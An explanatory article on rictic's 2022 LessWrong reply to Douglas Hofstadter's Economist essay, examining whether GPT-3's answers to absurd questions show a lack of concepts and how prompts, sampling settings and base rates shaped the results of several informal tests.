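# rictic's "Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense" and the dispute over nonsense questions

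## Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions and what they were meant to show

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* is a short post from June 2022 by rictic, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It disputes an essay published in The Economist on 9 June by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's publicly available large language model, a program that writes by continuing text, has no concepts behind its fluent prose. His evidence was a set of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they were serious. rictic replied that GPT-3 picks out such questions when told in the prompt that some will be nonsense. They disagree about whether a foolish answer shows that the model lacks understanding or only that nobody had told it a question could be nonsense.

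### How GPT-3 arrives at an answer

GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes these weights using a huge body of text, much of it from the web, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When a person types a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole text through the network again to get the next one.

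GPT-3 produces every answer this way, with no separate step for deciding whether a question deserves one. If it replies "that makes no sense," it does so because those words were a likely enough continuation of the text so far.

This means that one question can get quite different answers from what people loosely call one model. The words before the question affect the answer, since prompt and question form a single text. So does the version of the model. By mid-2022 OpenAI offered several under the name GPT-3, including text-davinci-002, which it had tuned to follow instructions and which rictic used. The answer also depends on temperature, the setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60%,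 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.7 these become roughly 69%, 26% and 5%, and as the temperature falls to 0, the probability of the most likely word approaches 100%.

At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3's answers can still vary considerably by chance, and 0.7 was the default in OpenAI's playground, the web page where most people tried GPT-3. A commenter under rictic's post used the playground to ask for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and sampled the answer several times. Two of the replies named different couples, a third named Harding's own parents, and a fourth was the phrase that rictic's prompt had reserved for nonsense questions.

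### The nine exchanges

Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender amused themselves by inventing questions to trip up GPT-3. Hofstadter's 2022 Economist essay, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, includes nine of them with GPT-3's answers.

The best of the nonsense questions are a pair. Asked "When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt?", GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?", it answered October 13, 2017. Both questions carry a false presupposition, something untrue that the question takes for granted, and "for the second time" adds another. Swapping the nouns is clever because it reverses what is crossing what while keeping the same words. Anyone who pictures the scene will find the second question even more absurd than the first,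 but GPT-3 just gave it a more precise date.

When GPT-3 was asked what fried eggs (sunny side up) eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. The question is nonsense because fried eggs are food and don't eat anything. People have toast and fruit with fried eggs, so the answer most likely came from words that appear near "eggs" and "breakfast" in ordinary writing, though nobody can check that from one exchange.

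Hofstadter relies most on an example about the Andromeda galaxy. He and Bender asked GPT-3 how many parts the galaxy would break into if a grain of salt were dropped on it, and its answer was an infinite number. Just before this, they had asked the same question about dropping a jelly bean on a violin, and the answer was four.

GPT-3's answers to the other four questions were that the world record for walking across the English Channel is 18 hours and 33 minutes, that there are about 1,000 pieces of sound in a cumulonimbus cloud and about 1,500 cumulus clouds in a mile-high vase, and that the reason why President Obama's number of friends isn't prime is that Obama himself isn't a prime number.

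These are not all nonsense in the same way. Eggs that eat breakfast and "pieces of sound" join concepts that do not fit. The violin question is sensible, and the answer is that the violin won't break. Obama's number of friends is either prime or not, so only the "why" is silly. The Channel question may not belong on the list, since, as rictic points out, a Sudanese refugee very nearly walked across through the tunnel in 2015. Hofstadter never states what GPT-3 should have answered. "That's nonsense" would be a good reply to the egg question, but a worse reply to the violin question than "one piece".

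### From foolish answers to missing concepts

Hofstadter argues that GPT-3 had read nothing about dropping things onto the Andromeda galaxy, so it had nothing to draw on and started "babbling randomly". He calls it "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it does not understand its own words and is unaware that it does not. He concludes that there are no concepts behind the scenes, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. So many clever people came away impressed, he thinks, because they ask easy questions whose answers appear somewhere in public text. In his view, GPT-3 handles those beautifully, and people who never ask anything stranger don't discover that the concepts are missing.

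The opening step is weaker than it looks, because language models constantly process sentences that nobody has written before and often continue them well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research, who was much more impressed by these systems, gives an example in a companion essay in The Economist. Before his essay went online, a Google search for the exact phrase "a wing is for producing" found nothing, yet Google's model LaMDA completed it with "lift". The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reprinted both essays that summer. Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, argues more generally that these networks train on far more text than they could memorise, so they must form some internal representation that carries over to new queries. If that is right, the lack of any text about salt and Andromeda cannot by itself explain the bad answer. Hofstadter needs a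 stronger premise, and he has one elsewhere in the essay, where he describes questions that stretch concepts "beyond their breaking points". The premise is presumably that anything with a concept of a galaxy would notice when a question stretches that concept too far.

"Randomly" is also too strong, because GPT-3 always answered questions beginning with "when" with a date and questions beginning with "how many" with a quantity. These answers show some understanding of what kind of thing each question asks for, but they show no understanding of what a galaxy is, which was Hofstadter's complaint.

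Hofstadter and Bender also inferred from GPT-3's failure to object that it could not tell the questions were nonsense. But the output shows which continuation was likely after that particular text. The network might distinguish absurd questions from sensible ones without making an objection likely. rictic challenged this inference by changing the prompt.

Hofstadter makes that hard to judge, because he gives no prompt, model version or settings. He calls the nine "sample exchanges" but does not say how many questions he and Bender tried, or whether GPT-3 ever rejected one. All nine questions are meant to be absurd. Without sensible questions for comparison, and a count of both kinds, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-3 fails to detect absurdity or answers any question it is given.

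It would also help to know whether the nine came from one session, because, as a commenter under rictic's post observed, once the text contains one made-up answer, more made-up answers are its natural continuation. Sejnowski similarly says that Hofstadter had "primed" GPT-3 with nonsense, but he inferred this from the printed exchanges. He also reran two of the questions. Under a prompt that described only a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 gave the Channel record as 10 hours and 33 minutes and dated the bridge's second trip across Egypt to 1978. These were the same kind of answer Hofstadter got, with entirely different details, which rather supports him on the babbling. When Sejnowski added a sentence telling the bot to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, it gave that reply to both.

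### Three claims in one essay

The title of the essay is about consciousness, the examples are about absurd questions, and concepts are supposed to connect the two. Hofstadter moves between these quickly enough that it is easy to miss how much the claims differ:

- *GPT-3 cannot tell sense from nonsense.* This concerns behaviour, and anyone with access to the model can test it by mixing sensible and absurd questions and counting the errors.
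- *GPT-3 has no concepts.* This concerns whatever produces the behaviour. The nine exchanges support it only if a system with concepts would have objected to the questions as Hofstadter and Bender put them.
- *GPT-3 is not conscious.* Here Hofstadter relies on a theory. Consciousness, in his view, requires a system to know itself as well as a person does, with its habits, strengths and weaknesses, and he calls this arrangement a "strange loop".

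The phrase "cluelessly clueless" makes these claims feel like one. It is a complaint about self-knowledge. A model that cannot identify its own guesses lacks knowledge of its weaknesses, which is one small ingredient of a strange loop. But a program could flag its guesses with perfect accuracy and still have nothing that Hofstadter would call an "I".

Hofstadter more or less grants this himself. He says that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day form "genuinely flexible concepts and recognise absurd inputs for what they are", but adds that this still would not amount to consciousness. So a model that caught every nonsense question would challenge his denial of concepts but not his denial of consciousness, because in that sentence he treats flexible concepts and the recognition of absurdity as parts of one achievement. If a model reliably recognised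 absurdity from text alone, he would have to explain how it did so without concepts.

Others separate concepts from consciousness more sharply than Hofstadter does. The blogger Andy Masley holds that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that current models understand but declines to claim that they have any inner experience. A reader who agrees with Masley can accept the claim in Hofstadter's title and still reject his verdict on concepts.

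In 2022, Hofstadter guessed that a machine with a strange loop was at least decades away, but he asked readers not to hold him to it.

### What Hofstadter has said since

Neither Hofstadter nor Bender appears to have answered rictic. Hofstadter has spoken about language models several times since, and about a year after the essay his view of them sounded very different.

Another LessWrong post, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, transcribes part of a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023. In the interview, Hofstadter described the "very traumatic experience" of watching his core beliefs about the world start to collapse. He thought machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people, though they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent yet. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, he felt there was "something more there that merits the word 'I'". The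 architecture had surprised him most, because signals in these networks travel in only one direction and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a system.

That surprise matters to his theory because the theory treats loops as central to a mind. Commenters replied that there is a loop of sorts, since each new word goes back in as input, and one compared this to writing down one's thoughts and rereading them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not think that counts. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) says that many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference was the secret of intelligence, yet engineers built systems that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks without building in self-reference, and the models' ability to talk about themselves came as a by-product.

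Hofstadter was alarmed about AI before he wrote the Economist essay. A comment under *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes a 2019 book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who heard him tell a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified". He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" to predict that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. So in 2022 he found GPT-3 hollow even though he already feared where AI was going. He was still contemptuous in 2023. In an essay from that summer, which the web note *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) excerpts, he called models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery.

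Both attitudes appear again in the summer of 2025, within three weeks of each other. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter by email whether ChatGPT still frightened him. Hofstadter said that it did, as did the rest of today's AI, and that he thought humanity was "playing with fire". In the 1990s he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine successors would count as "us". He had later changed the date in the title to 2093, and now he wondered about 2033.

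The AI critic Gary Marcus published a letter by Hofstadter in full in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* on 9 July 2025 (the date comes from Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*). Hofstadter had recently sent it to a reader who believed a chatbot had become conscious. He had received dozens of emails like the reader's, all excited about "recursion", and the chatbot passages in them read to him like regurgitated science fiction. He found in them "nothing that sounds (to my mind) like a genuine thinking being". He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. He also warned the reader about the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text, which is named after a 1960s chatbot.

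Hofstadter's diagnosis is close to the one from 2022. He argues that a model absorbs a great deal of text, recombines it smoothly, and impresses people who forget how much it has absorbed. But he based this judgment largely on the tone of passages that other people had obtained from chatbots, and he did not report asking the models any questions himself.

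## rictic's prompt and the case that the fault lay in the asking

rictic answered Hofstadter by warning GPT-3, before asking it anything, that some of the questions might be nonsense. The programmer Simon Willison copied out the wording a month later in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (2022). The prompt announces a series of questions and sets two rules: GPT-3 should reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and it should answer questions about "something that actually happened". It contains no worked examples of either.

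rictic used text-davinci-002 in OpenAI's playground, left every setting at its default, and flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a nonsense question or a real one. The post gives GPT-3's complete output from the first and only attempt, with no retries. rictic's conclusion was that GPT-3 can "reliably" distinguish Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions from sensible ones, so the exchanges in The Economist are no evidence that it can't. All this happened within ten days of Hofstadter's essay, because the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) had posted his own test of the prompt by 19 June.

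Flipping a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense was a good idea, because if the two types had alternated, GPT-3 could have continued the pattern without using the questions. rictic also published the first attempt whole, which rules out cherry-picking. But rictic still invented the wording, and a person who sets out to write nonsense tends to write something blatant. The coin also made about half the questions nonsense, a far higher share than in ordinary text, and one of the main objections to the post starts from that difference.

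### The Channel question

rictic's other complaint was that the Channel question isn't nonsense, because of the 2015 walk through the tunnel. A commenter noticed that rictic had not put this question to GPT-3. Another commenter then added it to the end of rictic's transcript, and GPT-3 gave a record of 14 hours and 45 minutes, set by Polly Glynn in 1994. Polly Glynn is a real British lawyer known for defending asylum seekers, but the record is made up.

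So the prompt did not stop GPT-3 from inventing facts. The commenter thought this was beside the point, because a wrong answer to a sensible question is an ordinary mistake and Hofstadter was complaining about something else. That seems fair, but it raises a problem for Sejnowski, who counted GPT-3's reply of "Nonsense" to the Channel question as a success. If rictic is right about the tunnel, the question made sense and GPT-3 was wrong to reject it.

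### The same argument two years earlier

People had already had most of this argument in July 2020, weeks after OpenAI began letting outsiders try GPT-3. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, wanted to know how close it was to passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he started every session with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each with a correct answer.

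GPT-3 told Lacker that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also told him that his foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it said yes. Lacker advised judges to ask some nonsense questions.

He warned that GPT-3's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and pointed out that the default prompt has no examples of nonsense. He did not conclude that GPT-3 had no concepts. Quorten (2020), a blogger who linked to the 6 July post later that month, thought the example prompt had constrained GPT-3 too tightly and that GPT-3 could easily pass some of the failed tests with a different prompt.

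Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had such a prompt. Replying to Lacker on Twitter, he said that it was "all about the prelude before the conversation", and that GPT-3 predicts what the AI in the text would do rather than what is right. His prelude described a conversation between a human and a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two nonsense questions as examples. rictic's catchphrase comes from this prelude, by way of the writer Gwern Branwen, who named such preludes "uncertainty prompts" because they give the model an explicit way to say that a question is nonsense or that it doesn't know the answer.

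### Sabeti's test

Cammarata told the blogger Arram Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. So Sabeti looked for the limits of the trick and wrote up what he found in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*.

He began by looking at the probabilities behind a single reply. Lacker had asked how many bonks are in a quoit, and GPT-3 had answered three. With Cammarata's prompt, the most likely next token was "yo", at about 36%, followed by "A" at 17.5%. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 answered that a quoit has two bonks. The prompt had made the objection more likely than the foolish answer but hadn't ruled the foolish answer out. At a temperature of 0.7, by the formula given earlier, GPT-3 would produce "A" about once for every 2.8 times it produced "yo". Someone who tried the question once at that setting could easily have decided that the prompt didn't work.

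For the main test, Sabeti set the temperature to 0 and wrote a longer prompt with eight sensible questions and five nonsense ones, each with a suitable reply. He added each test question to the end of this prompt and removed it before trying the next, so no answer could influence a later one.

| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
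| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible feats | Can a bulldozer fit inside a breadbox? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Random letters and numbers | i43iiu3098w09fwjij4? | 2 of 2 |
| Invented words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 2 of 2 |
| Real words that make no sense together | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 |
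| Category errors | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 |

GPT-3 caught 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. It missed a question about the volume of a square, which Sabeti thinks people get wrong too. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were unknowable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. The other two were about the address of San Francisco City Hall and why so many people still think communism is a good idea.

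The category errors are the most interesting part, because Sabeti followed them with sensible questions of the same form. GPT-3 called it nonsense to ask how many eyes a foot has, then said that a chicken has two and a spider eight. It rejected a question about a pencil's kidneys but accepted one about a cow's. It answered all five of these sensible questions correctly. Grammar doesn't distinguish them from the nonsense ones, so GPT-3 must have used something it had learned about feet and chickens, or at least about which words go together. Lacker's earlier question about his foot was almost the same as Sabeti's.

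The questions about impossible feats are less flattering. GPT-3 accepted all six as sensible, which counts as correct sorting, but it got four of the answers wrong. It said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. These errors seem better evidence for Hofstadter than most of his own, because GPT-3 needed no special permission to say "no", and did say it when Sabeti asked about jumping to the moon. (Even here the prompt may share the blame, since its only yes-or-no example had the answer "yes".)

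### How the examples misled GPT-3

One of Sabeti's common questions was how a computer hard drive works. GPT-3 dismissed it as nonsense with the reply "yo be real", which had twice the probability of the runner-up. But when Sabeti forced the reply to start with "A", GPT-3 correctly explained that a hard drive stores data using a magnetic field.

Sabeti found the cause in his own prompt. Both of the examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, so he had accidentally taught GPT-3 that "how" is a sign of nonsense. He added two sensible examples, about changing a tire and how a radio works, and asked again. This time GPT-3 answered properly, and "yo" wasn't among the ten most likely tokens. Sabeti's total of 29 includes this second answer, and would have been 28 with the first.

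He then rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions, keeping the wording as close as he could. GPT-3 accepted only two of eight. "How do you sporkle a morgle?" became "How do you spackle a wall?", which GPT-3 rejected by a small margin. It rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii, including why there are so many. It also rejected "Where do I learn to play piano?" but answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice."

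Sabeti calls this overfitting, meaning that GPT-3 had picked up accidental details of the examples along with the idea he was trying to teach. He doesn't mention that both "where" questions in his prompt were also nonsense. That would explain the piano questions, since by then he had fixed the problem for "how" but not for "where".

rictic's prompt avoids this problem by having no examples. The cost is that GPT-3 gets no help with what "nonsense" covers, and has to go by whatever the word suggests in that setting.

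### Asking for reasons

The reply "yo be real" doesn't explain why GPT-3 rejected a question, and Sejnowski tried to find out. Under both of the prompts he had used on Hofstadter's questions, GPT-3 correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona, so the added sentence about nonsense had not made it reject everything, though one sensible question is a weak test. He then wrote another prompt in which GPT-3 was to say "nonsense" and explain why whenever a question was nonsense or had "no clear answer".

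When asked how many angels can fit on a pin, GPT-3 replied that the question presupposes that angels are physical beings that take up space. This is a good answer because it identifies the false presupposition. But GPT-3 also classified "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense, on the grounds that ants come in a variety of sizes. That question is sensible, and "a few millimetres at most" would be an adequate answer for nearly all ants.

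Sejnowski says that people would regard both replies as reasoned if a human had given them. The ant reply is reasoned but wrong, and his wording invited the mistake by treating a question without a single exact answer as if it were nonsense. GPT-3 also wrote its verdict first and then continued from it, so it would have had to give some reason whether or not there was a good one. The explanations therefore show what GPT-3 could say about angels and ants, but not how it arrived at "nonsense".

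In another exchange, Sejnowski told GPT-3 to consider questions containing counterfactuals and asked how many planets there would be if Pluto were one. GPT-3 answered nine. So it didn't treat every counterfactual question as nonsense, at least when the prompt mentioned them.

### Why GPT-3 had played along

One commenter under rictic's post said GPT-3 reminded him of a student bluffing through an exam. The student can't make sense of the question, assumes the teacher must want something, and writes whatever looks most like an answer. Cammarata's remark from 2020 explains why GPT-3 would do this. When every question in a list has had a straight answer, the most likely continuation is another straight answer.

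Lacker's transcripts fit this well. He asked GPT-3 who had been president of the United States in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, and it named William Penn, Richard Bennett, James I and Elizabeth I. The United States did not exist yet, but Lacker noticed that all four were prominent political figures who had some authority over a forerunner of it at around the right time. A student who knew some history and felt obliged to write a name might well pick the same ones.

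Another commenter doubted that a shortage of refusals in the training text explains why GPT-3 bluffs, since people write "I don't know" online all the time. But they presumably don't often write it in lists of quiz answers, which Lacker's prompt resembled.

The comparison with a student doesn't settle much by itself, because students who understand nothing also bluff. To find out whether a student noticed that a question was absurd, the teacher must allow objections and check that the student still answers the sensible questions. Sabeti's 36 sensible questions therefore matter as much as his 15 nonsense ones.

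Made-up answers left in the text may also make further made-up answers more likely. A comment under the post illustrates this with the trick question about whether you have stopped beating your wife. Someone who answers "I guess so" will next have to give the date of the last beating. Honest replies likewise make more honest replies likely, which may have helped rictic, who apparently kept the whole series in one text. Sabeti removed each question, which ruled out both effects.

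This can explain why a run of bad answers continues, but not why it starts. When Sejnowski asked about the Channel under his plain prompt, the only earlier answer in the text was the correct one about Barcelona, but GPT-3 still invented a record. Imitation of a quiz better explains the first bad answer.

### Sejnowski's mirror

Sejnowski wanted to explain why three people who published conversations with language models in 2022 came to very different conclusions. Hofstadter found GPT-3 clueless. Blaise Agüera y Arcas found that Google's LaMDA could follow what people in a story believe about one another. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided that LaMDA was sentient and should be considered a person. Google suspended and later fired him.

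Sejnowski suggests that the models were reflecting their interviewers. The smarter the person and the prompts, the smarter the model appears, and someone who expresses a passionate view will get a stronger version back. He calls this a reverse Turing test, since the conversation may reveal more about the human than about the machine. He introduced himself to GPT-3 as a neuroscientist and asked it to summarise a technical abstract about synapses for a second-grader. The summary impressed his co-authors, although it missed some subtleties.

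The hypothesis weakens Lemoine's argument at least as much as Hofstadter's. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA's agreement after that opening is weak evidence of sentience, just as a straight answer to a silly question is weak evidence of cluelessness.

Sejnowski proposes a test in which human raters score the intelligence of the interviewer and of the model separately, to see whether the scores rise and fall together. He didn't run it, and his own three cases don't obviously pass. Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize, so if GPT-3 had mirrored his intelligence, it should have sounded brilliant, but it reflected the silliness of his questions instead. These models seem to take up the tone and assumptions of a conversation, which has little to do with how clever anyone is. Reflection can't fully explain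 the answers either, since nothing in Sabeti's prompt indicated that chickens have eyes and feet don't.

### What a failure can prove

In his July 2020 post *GPT-3*, Sabeti stated the principle behind rictic's reply. If GPT-3 fails at a task, he wrote, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Saying that GPT-3 can do a task means that at least one prompt gets it to do the task. One success is enough to prove this, but a failure doesn't disprove it, because there are always other prompts to try.

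He demonstrated the point with fiction. He gave GPT-3 the same title and made-up author each time and changed only the line above them, which introduced an award-winning short story in one version and a story from fanfiction.net in another. He collected five openings for each of four such lines, without choosing the best. In his judgment, the stories introduced as award-winning were better written, and the fanfiction had more spelling and grammar errors. Anyone who had seen only the fanfiction would have underestimated what GPT-3 could write.

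A correct answer doesn't always show that a model can recognize nonsense. A guesser would sort one question correctly half the time, but ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The prompt also mustn't give the answer away. rictic's prompt meets this condition because it doesn't identify which questions are nonsense. But a model can still attach the right label for a bad reason, as Sabeti found with questions beginning with "how". He discovered this only because he also asked sensible questions that began with that word.

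Taken literally, the principle is too generous about failure, because it would mean that no model could ever fail at anything. A failure that persists across many different, reasonable prompts is good evidence that the ability is missing, though not proof. By rictic's account, the failure that Hofstadter and Bender reported went away with the first prompt rictic tried.

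## What success under a special prompt shows: objections and replies

Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3, under rictic's prompt, was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. If so, it would also reply "yo be real" to odd but meaningful questions, and he designed his test to check whether it did.

### Odd questions that make sense

Davis objected that people say things like "yo be real" to absurd questions, but also to questions that hardly anyone could answer or that the asker can't really care about. So he allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and gave one example for each reply. GPT-3 should be able to say who wrote the Gettysburg Address, but not to name Lincoln's barber. The nonsense example was Hofstadter and Bender's question about pieces of sound in a cloud.

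Davis asked 25 questions with this prompt and published all of them. GPT-3 answered seven, five correctly and two incorrectly. It replied "I don't know" to 14 and "yo be real" to four, although three of those four were meaningful. One asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets). Another asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" to several easy questions, including whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged from this very small sample that GPT-3 was sorting the questions better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

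The results fit his suspicion only in part. The tomato question is extremely unusual, but GPT-3 didn't call it nonsense. Davis reran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 again answered "yo be real" where it had before, but gave wrong answers where it had previously answered "I don't know". If it had been sorting purely by oddness, more of those questions should have got "yo be real". The three questions it wrongly called nonsense were also the first three on Davis's list, right after an example that ended in "Yo be real". If Davis kept the questions in one text, GPT-3 may have been repeating itself.

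Some of his similar questions can be compared as small experiments. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster. It replied that it didn't know whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a schnauzer, but answered "No" when asked whether the lawyer owns the Golden Gate Bridge. A sensible person would say much the same. But GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad, and it predicted a solar eclipse over Buffalo on both 7 and 8 April 2024. Those two answers seem better evidence of missing concepts than any misplaced "yo be real", because the prompt left GPT-3 free to answer "No".

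### Unknown facts and unlikely questions

One commenter under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* tried rictic's prompt and got "yo be real" in reply to two sensible but obscure questions, about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and the size of the house where the abolitionist Lysander Spooner grew up. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 treats whatever it can't answer as nonsense, and that it might be more like a very sophisticated database lookup than a model of the world.

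Another commenter blamed the sampling and reran the questions with a "best of 20" setting, which generates 20 answers and keeps the most probable one. GPT-3 then answered that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house or of an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa. These answers were clearly better, but it also answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants can fit in one Tesla, a sensible question that it had answered correctly in the first run. The last five answers all began with "There is no record", so the first of them may have led to the other four. The second commenter also counted 40 as the correct number of chromosomes for a ginkgo tree, although the first commenter had found a source that gives 12 pairs.

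The first commenter then added a "don't know" option, much as Davis had, and GPT-3 answered "don't know" to both obscure questions. In the same run, it also rejected two questions that each offered two wrong answers. It replied that judicial precedents are not measured in feet or meters, and it rejected a question about whether to connect a mercury thermometer to a laptop with a USB or ethernet cable. But when the commenter started again with the same prompt and only two questions, GPT-3 went back to answering "yo be real" to the one about Harding's great-grandparents.

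A third commenter gave GPT-3 a long decimal multiplication and asked it how many cheeseburgers the president eats in a day, and it answered "yo be real" to both. This commenter suggested that GPT-3 was confusing "nonsense" with "low probability of being asked", as Davis also suspected. rictic's wording may be partly responsible, since it told GPT-3 to answer questions about "something that actually happened", and a multiplication isn't an event. But under the same wording GPT-3 added 2 and 2 and recommended a chess opening, so it wasn't applying that rule literally.

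These tests are small, and most of them used settings that make GPT-3's answers partly random. But in all of them, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to some questions that were merely obscure or odd. Allowing it to answer "I don't know" helped with the obscure ones, at least sometimes.

### How much the warning gives away

In a longer comment under the post, a reader grants that GPT-3 can spot nonsense after a warning, but argues that the warning makes this much too easy. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. The commenter guesses that, before reading a question, GPT-3 might in effect assign a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is nonsense, and that rictic's warning might raise this to 1 in 3.

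What matters is how much evidence the question itself must then supply. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds:

odds after reading the question = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the question's features are among nonsense questions than among sensible ones. Suppose GPT-3 objects once it is 80% confident that a question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1. If the chance of nonsense starts at 1 in 3, the starting odds are 1 to 2, so the likelihood ratio must be 8. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the ratio must be 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000.

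A simple trick could produce the ratio of 8. "Obama" and "prime number" come from different subjects, and a program could flag such mismatches without containing any facts about either. If 80% of nonsense questions have mismatched vocabulary and 10% of sensible ones do, the ratio is 8. For this trick alone to produce a ratio of 40,000, at most one sensible question in 40,000 could have mismatched vocabulary, even if every nonsense question did. That is implausible, because people ask sensible questions that mix subjects. Davis asked two, one about muses and planets, and one about whether Seoul has more residents than Minnesota has lakes. GPT-3 rejected the first and answered the second correctly.

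Several tricks together could do better. Likelihood ratios multiply when the clues are independent, so six independent clues with a ratio of 8 each would be enough to reach 40,000. But most clues of this kind are different ways of noticing that the words don't usually go together, so they would overlap heavily.

The commenter argues that understanding a subject lets someone recognize a trick question even if they initially thought one was unlikely. A student taking a hard exam in an unfamiliar subject may never put the chance of a trick question above 5%, while a student who knows the subject sees at once that the question is impossible. If so, Hofstadter and Bender were right to give no warning, because a warning removes the difficulty that made their questions a test of understanding.

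Sabeti's results can illustrate how much the base rate matters. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, GPT-3 flagged 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones. The table applies these rates to different mixtures of questions and repeats the calculation without the unknowable questions, which caused most of the false alarms.

| Share of questions that are nonsense | Chance that a "nonsense" verdict is right | The same, without the unknowable questions |
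|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 1 in 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If 1 question in 10,000 were nonsense, GPT-3 would wrongly reject about 2,000 sensible questions for each nonsense question it caught. A program that called every question sensible would make only one mistake in 10,000. The commenter makes the same point with an imaginary programmer who earns money for each question sorted correctly. If nearly all the questions are sensible, the programmer may never beat a program that accepts everything, even though a journalist who tries that program on five nonsense questions will write a scathing article about it.

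These figures don't estimate how GPT-3 behaved in ordinary use, because Sabeti measured the rates under a prompt full of nonsense examples. Without those examples, GPT-3 would have objected far less often to both nonsense and sensible questions. His sample is also much too small for the case where only one question in 10,000 is nonsense. For a "nonsense" verdict to be right 80% of the time in that case, GPT-3 could raise a false alarm on only about one sensible question in 43,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 130,000 sensible questions without a single false alarm.

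### Noticing nonsense and objecting to it

Others in the discussion replied that GPT-3's task isn't to work out whether a question is nonsense, so its failure to call one nonsense is little evidence about what it could detect. The person who made the base-rate argument was sceptical, arguing that GPT-3 predicts human text and so must predict whether a human would call the question nonsense.

That is true, but the chance that a question is nonsense and the chance that a respondent would say so can differ widely. Suppose that something in the network amounts to 99% confidence that Egypt has never crossed a bridge, but that respondents in quiz-like texts object to only one absurd question in 20. The probability of an objection is then about 5%, and if a made-up date is more likely, GPT-3 at a temperature of 0 will always give the date. If we add to the prompt that this respondent replies "yo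 be real" to nonsense, the probability of an objection rises to about 99%, although the network's confidence about Egypt has not changed.

The improvement under rictic's prompt has two possible explanations. The prompt includes a warning to expect nonsense, so GPT-3 may need only weak evidence to label a question as nonsense. It also includes instructions for responding to nonsense, so GPT-3's answers may now reflect strong evidence it already had. Cammarata's and Sabeti's prompts also include both, so none of the three sets of results can distinguish between these explanations.

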